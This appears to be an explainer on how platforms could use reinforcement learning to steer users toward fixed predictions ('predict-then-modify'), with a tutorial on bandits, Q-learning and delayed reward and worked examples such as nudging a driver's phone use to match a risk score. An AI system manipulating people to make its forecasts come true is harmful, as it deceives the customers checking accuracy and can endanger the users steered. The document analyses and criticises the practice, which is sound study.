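# How reinforcement learning with delayed reward lets a platform steer user behaviour toward its own predictions

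## What does it mean to steer users toward a prediction?

Internet platforms such as social networks, search engines and ride-sharing services record what their users do and use these records to predict what they will do next, such as click, buy, cancel, vote or drive badly. The prediction error is the difference between the prediction and what users eventually do. A platform can reduce this error by using more data and better models to improve its predictions, as is usual in statistics and machine learning. It can also keep the prediction the same and steer users toward the behaviour it predicted.

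A forecaster can steer an outcome toward its prediction only if it has some influence over that outcome. A weather service can improve its forecast but can't change the weather, whereas a platform decides which posts, prices and alerts reach each user, and when. Anything the platform does to one user at one moment, such as sending a notification, recommending a video or offering a discount, is a treatment, as the word is used in medical trials. Behaviour modification is the use of treatments to change what the user does. The platform can do this only indirectly, by changing what the user sees, which changes what the user feels or thinks and then, more or less reliably, how the user behaves.

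Shmueli and Tafti (2023), in *How to “improve” prediction using behavior modification*, analysed a strategy known as predict-then-modify. The platform first predicts a user's behaviour and fixes the prediction. Then, before anyone measures the outcome, it pushes the user's behaviour toward the predicted value. The quotation marks around "improve" in the title are deliberate, since the model itself is no better or worse than before.

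### Why accuracy sells

A platform has reason to steer users toward its predictions mainly because its customers check those predictions. These customers are businesses or agencies that pay for predictions about the platform's users, such as advertisers, insurers, political consultancies and police forces. Shoshana Zuboff, an emerita professor at Harvard Business School, calls what they buy "prediction products". In Nesta's *Professor Shoshana Zuboff on Surveillance Capitalism Q&A*, she describes them as calculations of what people will do now, soon and later. She says companies trade them in "behavioural futures markets", which began with online advertising and have spread to insurance, retail, finance, education and healthcare.

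*Making Predictions Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, an explainer on Statistics.com, gives two everyday examples of these products, both metrics in Google Analytics. One estimates the probability that a person will make a purchase, and the other estimates the probability that a recent visitor will stop visiting. Advertisers use them to decide whom to send an offer and whom to try to win back. Google also places the ads and arranges the search results, so it has some power over whether the purchase happens.

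The buyer of such a product is paying for certainty. *Surveil and Predict*, a review of Zuboff's work in La Vie des idées, explains that an advertiser prefers a user who is sure to click to one who will probably click, and prefers either to one who is unlikely to click. A customer can seldom inspect the platform's model, but it can ask for predictions about a sample of users and later compare them with what those users did. The platform with the smaller error gets the contract. Until the comparison is made, the platform still controls what the users see.

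### The driver who was supposed to be dangerous

Shmueli and Tafti illustrate the strategy with a fictitious case. A ride-sharing or social media platform wants to sell risk scores for drivers to an insurance company. The insurer is interested but first wants to know how accurate the scores are, perhaps to compare them with another platform's. The two companies agree on a measurable proxy for risk, how much a driver uses the app while driving, and on a horizon of seven days.

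1. The platform takes a prediction model that it has already trained on past data, or quickly retrains one on the drivers who matter to the insurer, such as those in one region.
2. It picks a sample of drivers on whom to demonstrate its accuracy, the showcase sample, and predicts each driver's rate of app use seven days ahead. It can hand these numbers to the insurer at once. They will not change again.
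3. Over the seven days it adjusts the volume, the type and the delivery of each driver's notifications, so that the driver's app use drifts toward the number already on file. The platform can see the remaining gap for every driver as the week goes on, and it uses that gap to choose what to send next.
4. On the seventh day it records the actual rates, compares them with the predictions and reports the error to the insurer.

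If the insurer likes the result, it buys scores for other drivers, perhaps on a continuing basis.

The usual error measure in the last step is the mean squared error. For $n$ drivers, with $\hat{y}_i$ the predicted rate for driver $i$ and $y_i$ the observed one, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2.$$

A platform can reduce a model's prediction error by changing what users do, while leaving the predictions the same. Suppose the model predicts that Ana will use an app for 12 minutes per hour of driving and that Ben will use it for 2. Without any steering, Ana would use it for 6 minutes and Ben for 5, so the squared errors would be 36 and 9, with a mean of 22.5. The platform then sends Ana more notifications, until she reaches 11 minutes, and sends Ben fewer, until he drops to 3. Each prediction is now off by one minute, so the mean squared error is 1 and the model looks excellent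 to the insurer.

Ana spends nearly twice as long on her phone at the wheel as she would have otherwise. The platform made her more dangerous because she was driving more safely than it had predicted. This can happen without anyone intending it. The system that chooses the notifications is designed only to keep the gap between predicted and actual behaviour small, so a careful driver with a bad score counts as an error to correct. Shmueli and Tafti conclude that the strategy "would turn high-risk predictions into high-risk realities".

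That does not hold for every driver with a high score. Consider a third driver, whose prediction is also 12 but who was heading for 18. The same system would quieten her app, and she would end the week safer, as Ben did. Whether the showcase sample as a whole becomes more dangerous depends on whether the model's scores were too high or too low to begin with. In general, though, the platform will stop a driver from beating a bad score where it can, which conflicts with the interests of its customer, the insurer. An insurer that learns of a driver's high risk would like that risk to fall, or at least would not want to pay someone for raising it. Even an insurer that cares only about accuracy gets a poor bargain, because the drivers whose scores it buys afterwards have not had a week of tailored notifications, and their behaviour may differ from the predictions much more than the demonstration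 suggested.

In an earlier, more lurid version of the scenario, retold in *Making Predictions Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, a financial company with a popular smartphone app sells the risk scores. It offers drivers with low and moderate scores ways to limit calls and notifications on the road, and it shows drivers with high scores beer advertisements towards the end of the working day. It is hard to imagine a person writing the second rule, but the explainer raises the concern that a fully automated system might arrive at it unaided. The automated system Shmueli and Tafti have in mind uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time.

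Other cases in their paper work the same way. A security agency wants scores for likely criminal behaviour, and the platform nudges people with high scores toward crime. A government wants to know which citizens are likely to fall seriously ill with Covid-19, and the platform encourages some users to travel to crowded places and keeps others at home. In both cases, as with the insurer, the customer wants the predictions in order to prevent the predicted outcome, and predict-then-modify does the most damage in such cases. The practice need not be sinister. A delivery company that promises a parcel at four o'clock and then pays the courier to speed up or slow down is also making its prediction come true. Most customers would call that good service, though a courier who has to hurry may disagree.

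### What else gets called steering

People use the same phrases, "self-fulfilling prophecy" above all, for several processes that work differently.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a platform's algorithm built to maximise clicks can do better by changing users' preferences than by satisfying them, because it is easier to find items that a more predictable user will click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. If he is right, users become more predictable only as a by-product of maximising clicks. No one has made a numerical prediction about a particular user, and no customer is waiting to check one.

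A thought experiment shows how a feed built for clicks differs from a predict-then-modify system. If Ana's forecast of 12 minutes were replaced with a forecast of 3 halfway through the week, a predict-then-modify system would reverse course and start to quieten her app. A feed built for clicks would carry on as before, because its goal never included the forecast. Proof that a feed makes its users more uniform or more extreme therefore would not show that the platform was pushing any of them toward a forecast.

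Predictions can also change behaviour because people hear about them. A stock recommendation moves the stock's price, and a patient or doctor who learns of a grim prognosis may act in a way that changes the outcome. Tim Hwang, then director of the Harvard-MIT Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, told the news site The Intercept in 2018 that "letting people know that predictions can happen can itself influence the results". Hearing a prediction can lead people to prevent the predicted outcome as easily as bring it about. By contrast, predict-then-modify doesn't require Ana to see her score, and it probably works better if she doesn't.

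Sometimes a prediction goes to an official with power over the person it concerns. In *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems*, Jessica (2025) introduces a working paper she wrote about this with Lydia Liu, Deb Raji, Angela Zhou and others. They argue that designers treat automated decision systems as solutions to prediction problems, but that the systems amount to policy interventions once in use because they change how decision-makers operate. For example, a caseworker who sees a high score treats the family differently, which changes the outcome. But the caseworker is trying to deal with the case, and nothing in the arrangement rewards her for making the outcome match the score.

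Predict-then-modify also differs from uplift modelling in the order of events. In uplift modelling, a standard marketing method, the marketer starts with a treatment and predicts whose behaviour it would change for the better, so that money goes where it has an effect. In predict-then-modify, the platform starts with a prediction about a person and looks for a treatment that will make it come true. Although the platform deceives a customer about a model, its strategy differs from the usual ways of cheating a model. An attacker who corrupts training data, or a loan applicant who arranges his affairs to get a better credit score, is trying to change the prediction, whereas the platform keeps the prediction and changes the person's behaviour.

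### Where the idea came from

The suspicion that platforms steer users toward their predictions predates the analysis of it. A document leaked to reporters in April 2018 described a Facebook service called "loyalty prediction". According to The Intercept's *Facebook Uses Artificial Intelligence to Predict Your Future Actions for Advertisers* (2018), Facebook offered to search its two billion users for the millions "at risk" of leaving one brand for a competitor, so that advertisers could reach them before they switched. The law professor Frank Pasquale worried about self-fulfilling prophecies: "once they've made this prediction, they have a financial interest in making it true."

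Pasquale's remark sums up the idea, but the product that prompted it is an awkward example. An advertiser buys a list of wavering customers in order to keep them, so if its advertisements work, the prediction turns out false and the advertiser gets what it wanted. The Intercept acknowledged this, noting that Facebook would have to either bring about the predicted event or show that it had helped to prevent it, and that it was unclear how Facebook could prove the latter. The incentive Pasquale describes is clearest where the customer judges the platform on accuracy alone, as the insurer does during its trial week. Facebook denied that it used FBLearner Flow, the software named in the report, for marketing, and said that it had been open about using machine learning for advertisements.

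In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Zuboff proposed an economic theory behind the suspicion. On her account, firms competed first over the quantity of behavioural data and then over its variety, until they discovered that the most predictive data come from intervening in people's lives to "nudge, coax, tune, and herd" them. She told Nesta that data scientists call this a shift from monitoring to actuation. However, the firms she describes push behaviour toward profitable outcomes, which are the same as predicted outcomes only when someone is paying for the prediction to be right.

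In *We Still Haven’t Reached the Best Part of the Trip*, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff complained of newsfeeds full of stories "designed to make us conform to our behavioral profiles". In a talk for Big Think, he gave the example of a platform that calculates a 70 or 80 percent chance that he will go on a diet next month and starts filling his feed with hints that he is looking fat. Steering users this way would reduce the platform's prediction error. Take 100 users, each with a forecast of 75 percent, and count a diet as 1 and no diet as 0. If 75 of them diet, as forecast, the mean squared error is 0.1875. If the feed drives all 100 to diet, the error falls to 0.0625, even though 75 percent is now the wrong probability for all of them. Rushkoff's example was hypothetical, and he gave no evidence that a platform had done this.

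Pasquale, Zuboff and Rushkoff had described a motive, but none of them had given an account that a statistician could work with. Shmueli, then at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, set out to write one with Tafti, and they posted a preprint in August 2020. The next month, Shmueli (2020) gave *“Improving” Prediction of Human Behavior Using Behavior Modification* as a plenary lecture to a conference of industrial statisticians. She argued that platforms have a strong incentive to "make the prediction true", because a platform whose users conform to its forecasts can boast of both its accuracy and its power to change behaviour. Shmueli and Tafti revised the paper in 2022, and the *International Journal of Forecasting* published it in 2023 (39(2), 541–555). The same issue carried a commentary on the paper's ethics, *Ethics and interventions* (Provost, 2023), and Shmueli and Tafti wrote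 a rejoinder.

Their main technical contribution is a formula that splits the error after steering into its sources, which makes it possible to work out when pushing users would make a model look better and when it would backfire. They analyse the strategy as a possibility and offer no new evidence that any platform has carried it out. They do think it "likely to occur", because platforms have the motive and already run the kind of software that could do it.

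## How does the system decide which treatment each user gets next?

During the showcase week, the ride-sharing platform decides many times a day what to send Ana, if anything. Reinforcement learning software makes such decisions by repeating a short loop for each user. The loop is easier to see in a simpler case than the insurer's, so suppose Ana's app sends her notifications and the platform wants her to open them.

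1. The system reads Ana's state, meaning whatever it records about her and uses to make the choice: the hour, the day of the week, the number of notifications she has received today, the time since she last opened the app.
2. It picks an action, which is another word for a treatment. Here the actions are "send" and "wait".
3. It records her response as a number, the reward. An opened notification counts as 1 and an ignored one as 0.
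4. It uses the reward to update its policy, the rule that maps each state to an action or to a probability for each action.
5. Ana moves to a new state, and the loop starts again. This move is the transition. It depends partly on the action, since a notification adds one to today's count and may annoy her, and partly on events outside the platform's control, such as a long meeting.

A problem laid out like this is a Markov decision process. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for what happens next. If the state doesn't include the fact that Ana ignored five notifications yesterday, the app will treat her like someone who opened all five.

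Predict-then-modify uses the same loop, with changes only to the state and the reward. Shmueli and Tafti write the treatment for each user as a function of the user's stored prediction, profile and current behaviour. So Ana's state has to include both her forecast of 12 minutes and her current rate of app use, and the reward has to rise as the gap between them closes.

A system can be sequential and personalised without learning. Deliu, Williams and Chakraborty (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Modern Biostatistics*, describe a weight-loss programme that gives obese participants an app plus coaching and everyone else the app alone. After two weeks, people losing more than half a pound a week carry on as before, while the others get text messages as well. The programme is personalised because the treatment depends on the participant's records, and sequential because the second choice depends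 on the response to the first. But its designers wrote the rule in advance, and it stays the same for every participant. An online learning system revises its rule while it is running, using the results from earlier participants.

### From averages to whole sequences

A multi-armed bandit, the simplest kind of learner, ignores the state altogether. It takes its name from a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Say Ana's app sends her one notification a day, in the morning, at midday or in the evening. The bandit keeps a running average of the reward for each time slot and updates the average for the slot it has just used. *Model-Free Methods*, a textbook chapter, derives the rule for a running average, which for a bandit becomes

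$$Q(a)\leftarrow Q(a)+\frac{1}{n}\bigl(r-Q(a)\bigr).$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the estimated value of slot $a$, $r$ is the latest reward and $n$ is the number of notifications sent in that slot so far, including the latest. Suppose Ana opened 3 of her first 9 evening notifications, so the evening estimate is 0.333. She opens the tenth, and the estimate rises to $0.333+\frac{1}{10}(1-0.333)=0.4$, or 4 out of 10. The morning and midday estimates don't change, because nobody knows what Ana would have done with a notification at another hour. If an engineer replaces $1/n$ with a constant such as 0.1, older responses gradually lose weight and the estimate never quite settles, which helps if Ana changes her routine.

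Yancey and Settles (2020), in *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications*, used a bandit to choose reminders for the language app Duolingo. They had to adapt the standard bandit because a reminder loses some of its effect on people who have just seen it and regains it with time. They reported 0.5 percent more daily active users and 2 percent higher retention of new users than with a strong baseline.

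A contextual bandit makes the estimates depend on the state, so it can learn that evenings work on weekdays and middays at weekends. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) sets out a well-known version, LinUCB. It describes the state as a list of numbers $x$ and gives each action $a$ its own list of weights $\hat\theta_a$. The estimated reward is the sum of the state's numbers, each multiplied by its weight. After action $a$ brings reward $r$, the update is

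$$A_a\leftarrow A_a+xx^{\top},\qquad b_a\leftarrow b_a+rx,\qquad \hat\theta_a=A_a^{-1}b_a.$$

The matrix $A_a$ records the states in which the system has tried the action, and $b_a$ sums the rewards that followed. The system uses both to refit a regression after every response.

Both kinds of bandit assume that the current action has no effect on future contexts, as Fernández del Río, Leong and colleagues (2024) state in *Adaptive User Journeys in Pharma E-Commerce with Reinforcement Learning*. For notifications this is doubtful. A third message in one afternoon may get a click and also bring Ana closer to switching notifications off, but a bandit counts only the click. In *Is now a good time?*, O'Brien, Wu and colleagues raised this problem at Twitter. They used reinforcement learning to decide when to send push notifications and found better user retention in a production experiment.

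Full reinforcement learning drops the assumption. It estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state, and it counts the worth of the next state as part of the result. In Q-learning, a standard method, the update is

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\Bigl[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Bigr].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ replaces the $1/n$ used for the bandit, $s'$ is the state after the transition, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much weight later rewards get. The term with the maximum is the estimated value of continuing from $s'$ with the best action available there. If $\gamma$ is 0, this term vanishes and the system learns only the immediate reward in each state, as a contextual bandit does.

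Reinforcement learning is worth the added complexity only for some problems. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018), a paper on Facebook's reinforcement learning software, describes a tool that checks this before training. It fits a model to logged data and looks for a feature of the state, such as today's notification count, that the actions change and that also helps to predict the reward. If no feature of the state helps to predict the reward, engineers can treat the problem as a bandit.

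### Sending the notification that looks worse

A system that always picked the action with the highest estimate could settle permanently on a bad one. If Ana missed her first two midday notifications because her phone's battery was dead, the midday estimate would be zero, so the app would never send at midday again and would get no new responses to correct the estimate. The system therefore has to explore, which means sometimes choosing an action that doesn't have the highest estimate.

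LinUCB does this by adding a bonus for uncertainty. It chooses the action with the highest score

$$x^{\top}\hat\theta_a+c\sqrt{x^{\top}A_a^{-1}x},$$

where the constant $c$ sets how strongly the system favours actions it knows little about. Take weekdays only, so that the state is just the number 1, and let $c$ be 0.5. The algorithm starts each $A_a$ at 1, so after 9 evening notifications and 3 opens, $A$ is 10 and the estimate is 0.30. After 3 midday notifications and 1 open, $A$ is 4 and the estimate is 0.25. The bonuses are 0.16 for the evening and 0.25 for midday, which bring the scores to 0.46 and 0.50. The app sends at midday, although its own estimate says that the evening is better. If Ana ignores the message, the midday score drops to 0.42 and the evening is next. If she opens it, the score jumps to 0.62 and midday gets another turn.

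A cruder method, epsilon-greedy, picks an action at random a fixed share of the time, say 10 percent, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose Ana would open 40 percent of evening notifications, 30 percent of midday ones and 20 percent of morning ones. An app that never explores and gets stuck on midday loses 10 opens per 100 notifications, compared with sending them all in the evening. An app that has found the evening but still explores 10 percent of the time loses one per 100. *Multi-Armed Bandits*, a set of university lecture slides, calls this loss regret and notes that the total grows at a steady rate in both cases. Engineers can slow that growth by reducing exploration as the estimates improve.

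As a result, the odds of each treatment change over time. When Ana installs the app, the estimates are close together, and she is about as likely to get a notification in the morning as in the evening. A few months later, under epsilon-greedy with three slots, about 93 percent of her notifications arrive in the slot with the highest estimate and about 3 percent in each of the others. If exploration falls to zero, the system stops choosing the weaker slots and can no longer detect whether they are still weaker.

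Some platforms give every option a minimum chance of being chosen, so that the system doesn't send one favourite almost every time. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) reports a test of a contextual bandit that chose among five push messages and sent 10 percent of its traffic at random, so every message kept at least a 2 percent chance. The paper also describes an earlier test on a large consumer marketplace, which sent about five messages in nearly equal shares. The messages that did best on the same-day signal used as the reward tended to do worst at producing conversions, with a correlation of about −0.8. With so few messages, this is a warning sign rather than a firm result, but it would not have been visible in a log consisting almost entirely of one message.

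### Learning from logs

A new system usually learns from existing data before it is tried on live users. Facebook's engineers, as Gauci and colleagues explain, usually train the first version of a policy on records left by the system it will replace, then test it on a fraction of users. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) calls this off-policy learning, because the data come from one policy, the logging policy $\mu$, while the engineers want to know about another, the target policy $\pi$.

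The log is lopsided, because it holds many examples of the actions that the old policy favoured. Importance sampling, a standard correction, weights each logged reward by how much more often the new policy would have taken the same action:

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid s_i)}\,r_i .$$

Suppose the old policy sent 80 percent of notifications in the evening and 20 percent at midday. Of 1,000 logged notifications, users opened 240 of the 800 sent in the evening and 80 of the 200 sent at midday, which is 32 percent overall. A new policy would send 20 percent in the evening and 80 percent at midday. To estimate its open rate from the old log, the platform weights each evening open by 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and each midday open by 0.8/0.2, or 4. The weighted total is 60 plus 320, or 380 opens per 1,000 notifications, so the platform can estimate without running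 the new policy that users would open 38 percent of its notifications.

The calculation requires the probability of each logged action when the old system took it, so Facebook's product teams store that probability along with the action and the reward. Wrong probabilities bias the estimate, as does any factor that influenced both the choice of action and the user's response but is missing from the log. For example, the old system might have held back messages to people on holiday without recording that it did so.

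Long sequences are harder because the weights multiply. The old policy would send at midday on all seven days in one week out of 78,125, while the new policy would do so in about one week out of five. When such a week appears in the log, it gets a weight of $4^7$, or 16,384, so one person's mood can greatly change the estimate. To get steadier results, Horizon also runs estimators that combine the weights with a model of the reward. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) applies corrections over several steps while training a recommender. In offline tests, the recommender was less likely than one supervised rival to retrieve items with poor long-term scores, but about as likely as another.

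No weighting can recover the result of a treatment that the old policy never tried. If the app has never sent a notification at midnight, then $\mu$ is zero for midnight and the log has no midnight rows to weight. A neural network will still produce a value for midnight, but Gauci and colleagues warn that such values can be wildly unrealistic, a fault known as extrapolation error. This error is especially harmful in Q-learning, which looks for the action with the highest value and so tends to pick actions whose values are overestimated. To learn the actual effect of midnight notifications, the platform has to send some.

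### One user or millions

If Ana gets five notifications a day, a showcase week yields 35 responses from her. That is far too few to learn from scratch which of dozens of combinations of wording, timing and format work on her. At the same rate, a platform with a million drivers gets five million responses a day. Large systems therefore tend to pool their data and fit one policy to everybody's responses. Under that policy, different people get different treatments because they are in different states. If such a system sends Ana a message in the evening, it does so because people with records like hers opened theirs in the evening.

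Pooling works badly for Ana if she is unlike other people with similar records. An engineer can reduce the problem by adding some of her own history to the state, such as the share of evening messages she has opened. The pooled policy can then contain a rule for people who ignore evening messages, and that rule will apply to Ana within days, even if the policy never changes.

Shmueli and Tafti expect a predict-then-modify system to learn from the showcase users themselves during the week. Earlier data, they argue, would probably serve a different objective, such as engagement, would have to come from many more users than the showcase sample, and could not exploit individual differences in how people respond. The different objective is a weaker objection than it looks, because Horizon's logs store the measured outcomes separately and engineers combine them into a reward only when training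 begins, so they can try a new formula on old data. A platform that has logged its notifications and the app use that followed could work out afterwards how far each driver ended up from a forecast, and train a policy to close such gaps. That policy could steer Ana all week by using her remaining gap as part of her state, without learning anything new about her. Learning during the week would still help with drivers who respond in unusual ways, but the strategy may not depend on it.

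### Facebook's Horizon

Facebook once used supervised models to filter push notifications. The models predicted how likely a person was to click and how likely the notification was to lead to a meaningful interaction, and a weighted sum of these predictions determined whether the notification went out. Gauci and colleagues thought this method missed effects that appear long after the decision, or that no one can trace to a single notification. They used Horizon to train a replacement for certain types of notification.

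The state describes the person and the candidate notification. The two actions are to send it or to drop it. The reward counts interactions and activity on Facebook and subtracts a penalty for each notification sent, with no term for matching a forecast. A deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of a table, estimates the value of each action, and the system sends the notification if

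$$\operatorname{sigmoid}\bigl(Q(\text{send})-Q(\text{drop})\bigr)\ge\text{threshold}.$$

The sigmoid function maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If sending has a value of 2.1 and dropping has a value of 1.7, the difference of 0.4 becomes 0.60, and the system sends the notification if the threshold is 0.55. Someone who would have visited Facebook anyway has a high value for both actions, so the difference is small and the system drops the message. A separate controller adjusts the threshold to keep the mix of sending and dropping close to that of the old policy. Any gain therefore had to come mainly from sending different notifications rather than more of them.

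Facebook retrained the model every day on tens of millions of transitions from people already receiving its choices, with some exploration mixed in. In an A/B test, the new policy matched the old one at first and then outperformed it. Gauci and colleagues credit the daily retraining, because a model that learns from its own recent choices has to extrapolate less. That is plausible, but a policy aimed at slow changes in habit might produce a growing advantage even without retraining, and the test did not distinguish between the two explanations. The researchers report a significant improvement in activity and meaningful interactions but do not give its size.

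### Douyin and LinkedIn

A newer system of the same kind, called STEPS, runs on Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video app, which has over a billion users. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how STEPS chooses when to check on a user as well as whether to send a message. One model sets the time of the next check, up to 24 hours ahead. A second model then decides whether to send a message, and a small filter discards unpromising checks before they use much computing power. Some events, such as a live broadcast by someone the user follows, also trigger a check.

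The state includes the user's features, the current time and the time of the previous push. The system gets a positive reward when an inactive user becomes active and a negative one for bad outcomes such as the user disabling notifications, and ByteDance can change the balance between them without retraining. The models learned from more than six months of logs. In a 14-day test with random assignment, STEPS raised users' active days by 0.2843 percent, or about one extra day for every 350, compared with a system that planned each user's notifications before the day began. It also reduced the number of users who revoked notification permission by 1.9089 percent. A learned model that checked users at fixed intervals, using a similar amount of computing, did slightly worse than the planned schedule, so much of the gain seems to come from choosing when to check.

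STEPS also had to learn from flawed logs. One version of the sending model learned values directly from the rewards that had followed each logged action. In live tests, its early gain shrank to almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues think this was probably because those rewards reflected the poor choices of earlier systems. A version trained with a Q-learning target, which assumes the best available action from the next step on, kept its gain. The finished system treats users differently even when they look the same at a given moment. When a user hasn't opened Douyin by the evening, STEPS becomes more likely to send a push if that user is usually active and less likely if they are rarely active.

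LinkedIn's system chooses between sending a push notification, showing a badge on the app's icon and doing nothing. Ocejo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers*, collected a week of epsilon-greedy data from 2 percent of users and trained a model to imitate the choices that had led to high rewards. In a week-long test, the model produced 0.72 percent more sessions with 1.68 percent fewer notifications than LinkedIn's earlier reinforcement learning policy. Its reward combines actual visits, a penalty for notification volume and the probability of a click, as estimated by LinkedIn's own prediction models. A message that LinkedIn expects Ana to click can therefore raise the reward even if she ignores it, and the system gains nothing from making that prediction come true.

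## What does delayed reward add?

Shmueli and Tafti list three features that make reinforcement learning useful for predict-then-modify: it intervenes, it learns online, and its reward can arrive late. A system that counts later rewards can choose a treatment that does worse today in order to change how the user responds next week. This is a bigger advantage than the one Shmueli and Tafti briefly give for late reward, that it lets the system improve step by step, which a bandit that keeps a running average of clicks can also do.

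People use "delay" to mean two things. Sometimes the platform has to wait for a result, as when a customer sees an advertisement on Monday and buys on Thursday. At other times the treatment changes the user, so the platform's later actions affect her differently. Waiting slows learning, but only a change in the user gives the system a reason to plan treatments as a sequence.

### Adding up future rewards

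To compare sequences, the system needs a single number for a whole run of rewards. This number is the return. It adds up all the rewards from now on, and shrinks each one by the discount factor $\gamma$ for every step of waiting:

$$G_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the treatment at step $t$. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a click now counts as 1, a click at the next step as 0.9 and a click seven steps from now as about 0.48. If the steps never end, $\gamma$ has to be below 1, or the sum can grow without limit.

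How far ahead the system effectively plans also depends on the length of a step. With one decision a day and a discount factor of 0.9, a reward a week away keeps nearly half its weight. With five notifications a day and the same discount factor, that reward keeps about 2.5 percent of its weight.

The return depends partly on luck and partly on the platform's later choices, so the system works with an average. The value function $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the system follows policy $\pi$ from then on. For the best possible policy, written with a star, the values satisfy the Bellman equation:

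$$V^*(s)=\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[r+\gamma V^*(s')\mid s,a\bigr].$$

For each available treatment, the equation adds the average immediate reward to the discounted value of the state the treatment leads to. The highest total is the value of the current state, and the system picks the treatment that gives it. The system can compare very long plans by looking one step ahead, because $V^*(s')$ already includes the rewards that come later.

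### A recommendation that pays off later

Suppose an app shows Ana one item at each step and gets a reward of 1 for each click. She clicks on item A with probability 0.5, however often she sees it. She clicks on item B with probability 0.3, but once she has seen it, she clicks on every later item with probability 0.7. The expected reward is the same whether item B is the first episode of a good serial or a post that makes her angry enough to keep checking the replies.

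If the app always shows A, or shows B once and then carries on with anything, the expected returns are

$$V_A=\frac{0.5}{1-\gamma},\qquad V_B=0.3+\gamma\,\frac{0.7}{1-\gamma}.$$

At a discount factor of 0.5, both plans are worth 1.0. At 0.9, the plan with A is worth 5.0 and the plan with B is worth 6.6, so the system shows B and changes the user. It does this immediately because showing A first and B afterwards would be worth $0.5+0.9\times 6.6$, or 6.44.

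Ana's click probabilities are the same in both calculations. The engineer who raised the discount factor from below 0.5 to 0.9 may have only wanted a less short-sighted recommender, and the reward has no term for changing anyone. Researchers use simulated recommenders to study whether learning systems find such plans by themselves.

The app has no forecast to match, so this isn't predict-then-modify. If its reward depended on keeping Ana's click rate close to a forecast of one half, it would keep showing A, even with a discount factor of 0.9.

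### How credit reaches earlier treatments

The example is easy to solve because it states all the probabilities, but a platform doesn't know them. Rawat distinguishes dynamic programming, which solves the Bellman equation with a known model of rewards and transitions, from reinforcement learning, which estimates values from observed transitions alone.

One way to estimate them is to wait until the sequence ends, add up the rewards and average the totals over many users. This is a Monte Carlo method. Temporal-difference learning doesn't wait. After each step it updates the value of the state the user has just left:

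$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\bigl[r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\bigr].$$

The expression in brackets is the temporal-difference error, which measures how far a single observed step departs from what the current estimates imply. Q-learning applies the same correction to each state-action pair.

Suppose the app tried item B early on, when it had no data on how people behave afterwards, and estimated its value at 0.3. It has since collected data on users who have seen B, and its estimate for their state has risen to 7. Now it shows B to Ben, who ignores it. The reward is 0, but Ben moves to a state worth 7, so the target is $0.9\times 7=6.3$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for B triples from 0.3 to 0.9, even though Ben didn't click on it.

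This works only if the state distinguishes users who have seen B from the rest. Otherwise the system assigns the same future value after showing A as after showing B, and compares only the immediate clicks, whatever its discount factor.

Credit for a delayed reward can also take a long time to reach the earliest decisions. Suppose the system makes one decision a day from Monday to Sunday and gets its only reward, 10 points, on Sunday evening. All the estimates start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and there is no discounting. After the first driver's week, Sunday's estimate is 5 and the other days' are still 0. After the second driver's, Sunday's is 7.5 and Saturday's is 2.5. Monday's estimate doesn't change until the seventh driver. Engineers speed this up by replaying the same records many times, or by using several days of rewards in each update before relying on an estimate.

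Recommenders tend to use temporal-difference learning because collecting whole histories is impractical with so many users and items, according to *Value Function Decomposition in Markov Recommendation Process* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, most of them at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, point to a weakness in the standard update, whose target mixes randomness in the user's behaviour with randomness in the system's own choices. A user may skip an attractive video because something else distracts her, or the system may be exploring and make a poor recommendation next. Either event can lower the estimated value of a good recommendation.

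To fix this, they learn two functions that correct each other. They fit $Q(s,a)$ to $r+\gamma V(s')$, where $V$ averages over the system's random choices, and they fit $V(s)$ to $Q(s,a)$, where $Q$ averages over the user's random choices. In tests with simulated users built from public datasets, this method found better policies, and it still worked when the system explored so heavily that the standard method's recommendations collapsed. Simulated users are likely to be more regular than real ones, so the size of the gain may not carry over to a live app.

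### Bursts and habits

Delayed effects also matter for predict-then-modify. In a second example, Dan uses an app for 4 minutes per hour of driving. The platform has predicted 9 minutes, and the insurer will check the prediction after two periods. In each period the platform can choose one of two treatments. A "burst" of notifications adds 3 minutes immediately but annoys Dan, which cuts his use by 2 minutes in the next period. A "habit" treatment, such as a daily streak, adds nothing at first but adds 2 minutes in the next period. Otherwise Dan's use stays the same from one period to the next.

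| Plan | Use after period 1 | Use after period 2 | Final squared error | Squared errors, both periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst, burst | 7 | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Burst, habit | 7 | 5 | 16 | 20 |
| Habit, burst | 4 | 9 | 0 | 25 |
| Habit, habit | 4 | 6 | 9 | 34 |

A greedy system, which closes as much of the gap as it can in each period, picks a burst both times, and Dan ends at 8. A system rewarded only on the final error picks the habit first and then a burst. The gap stays at 5 for the whole first period, but Dan ends at exactly 9.

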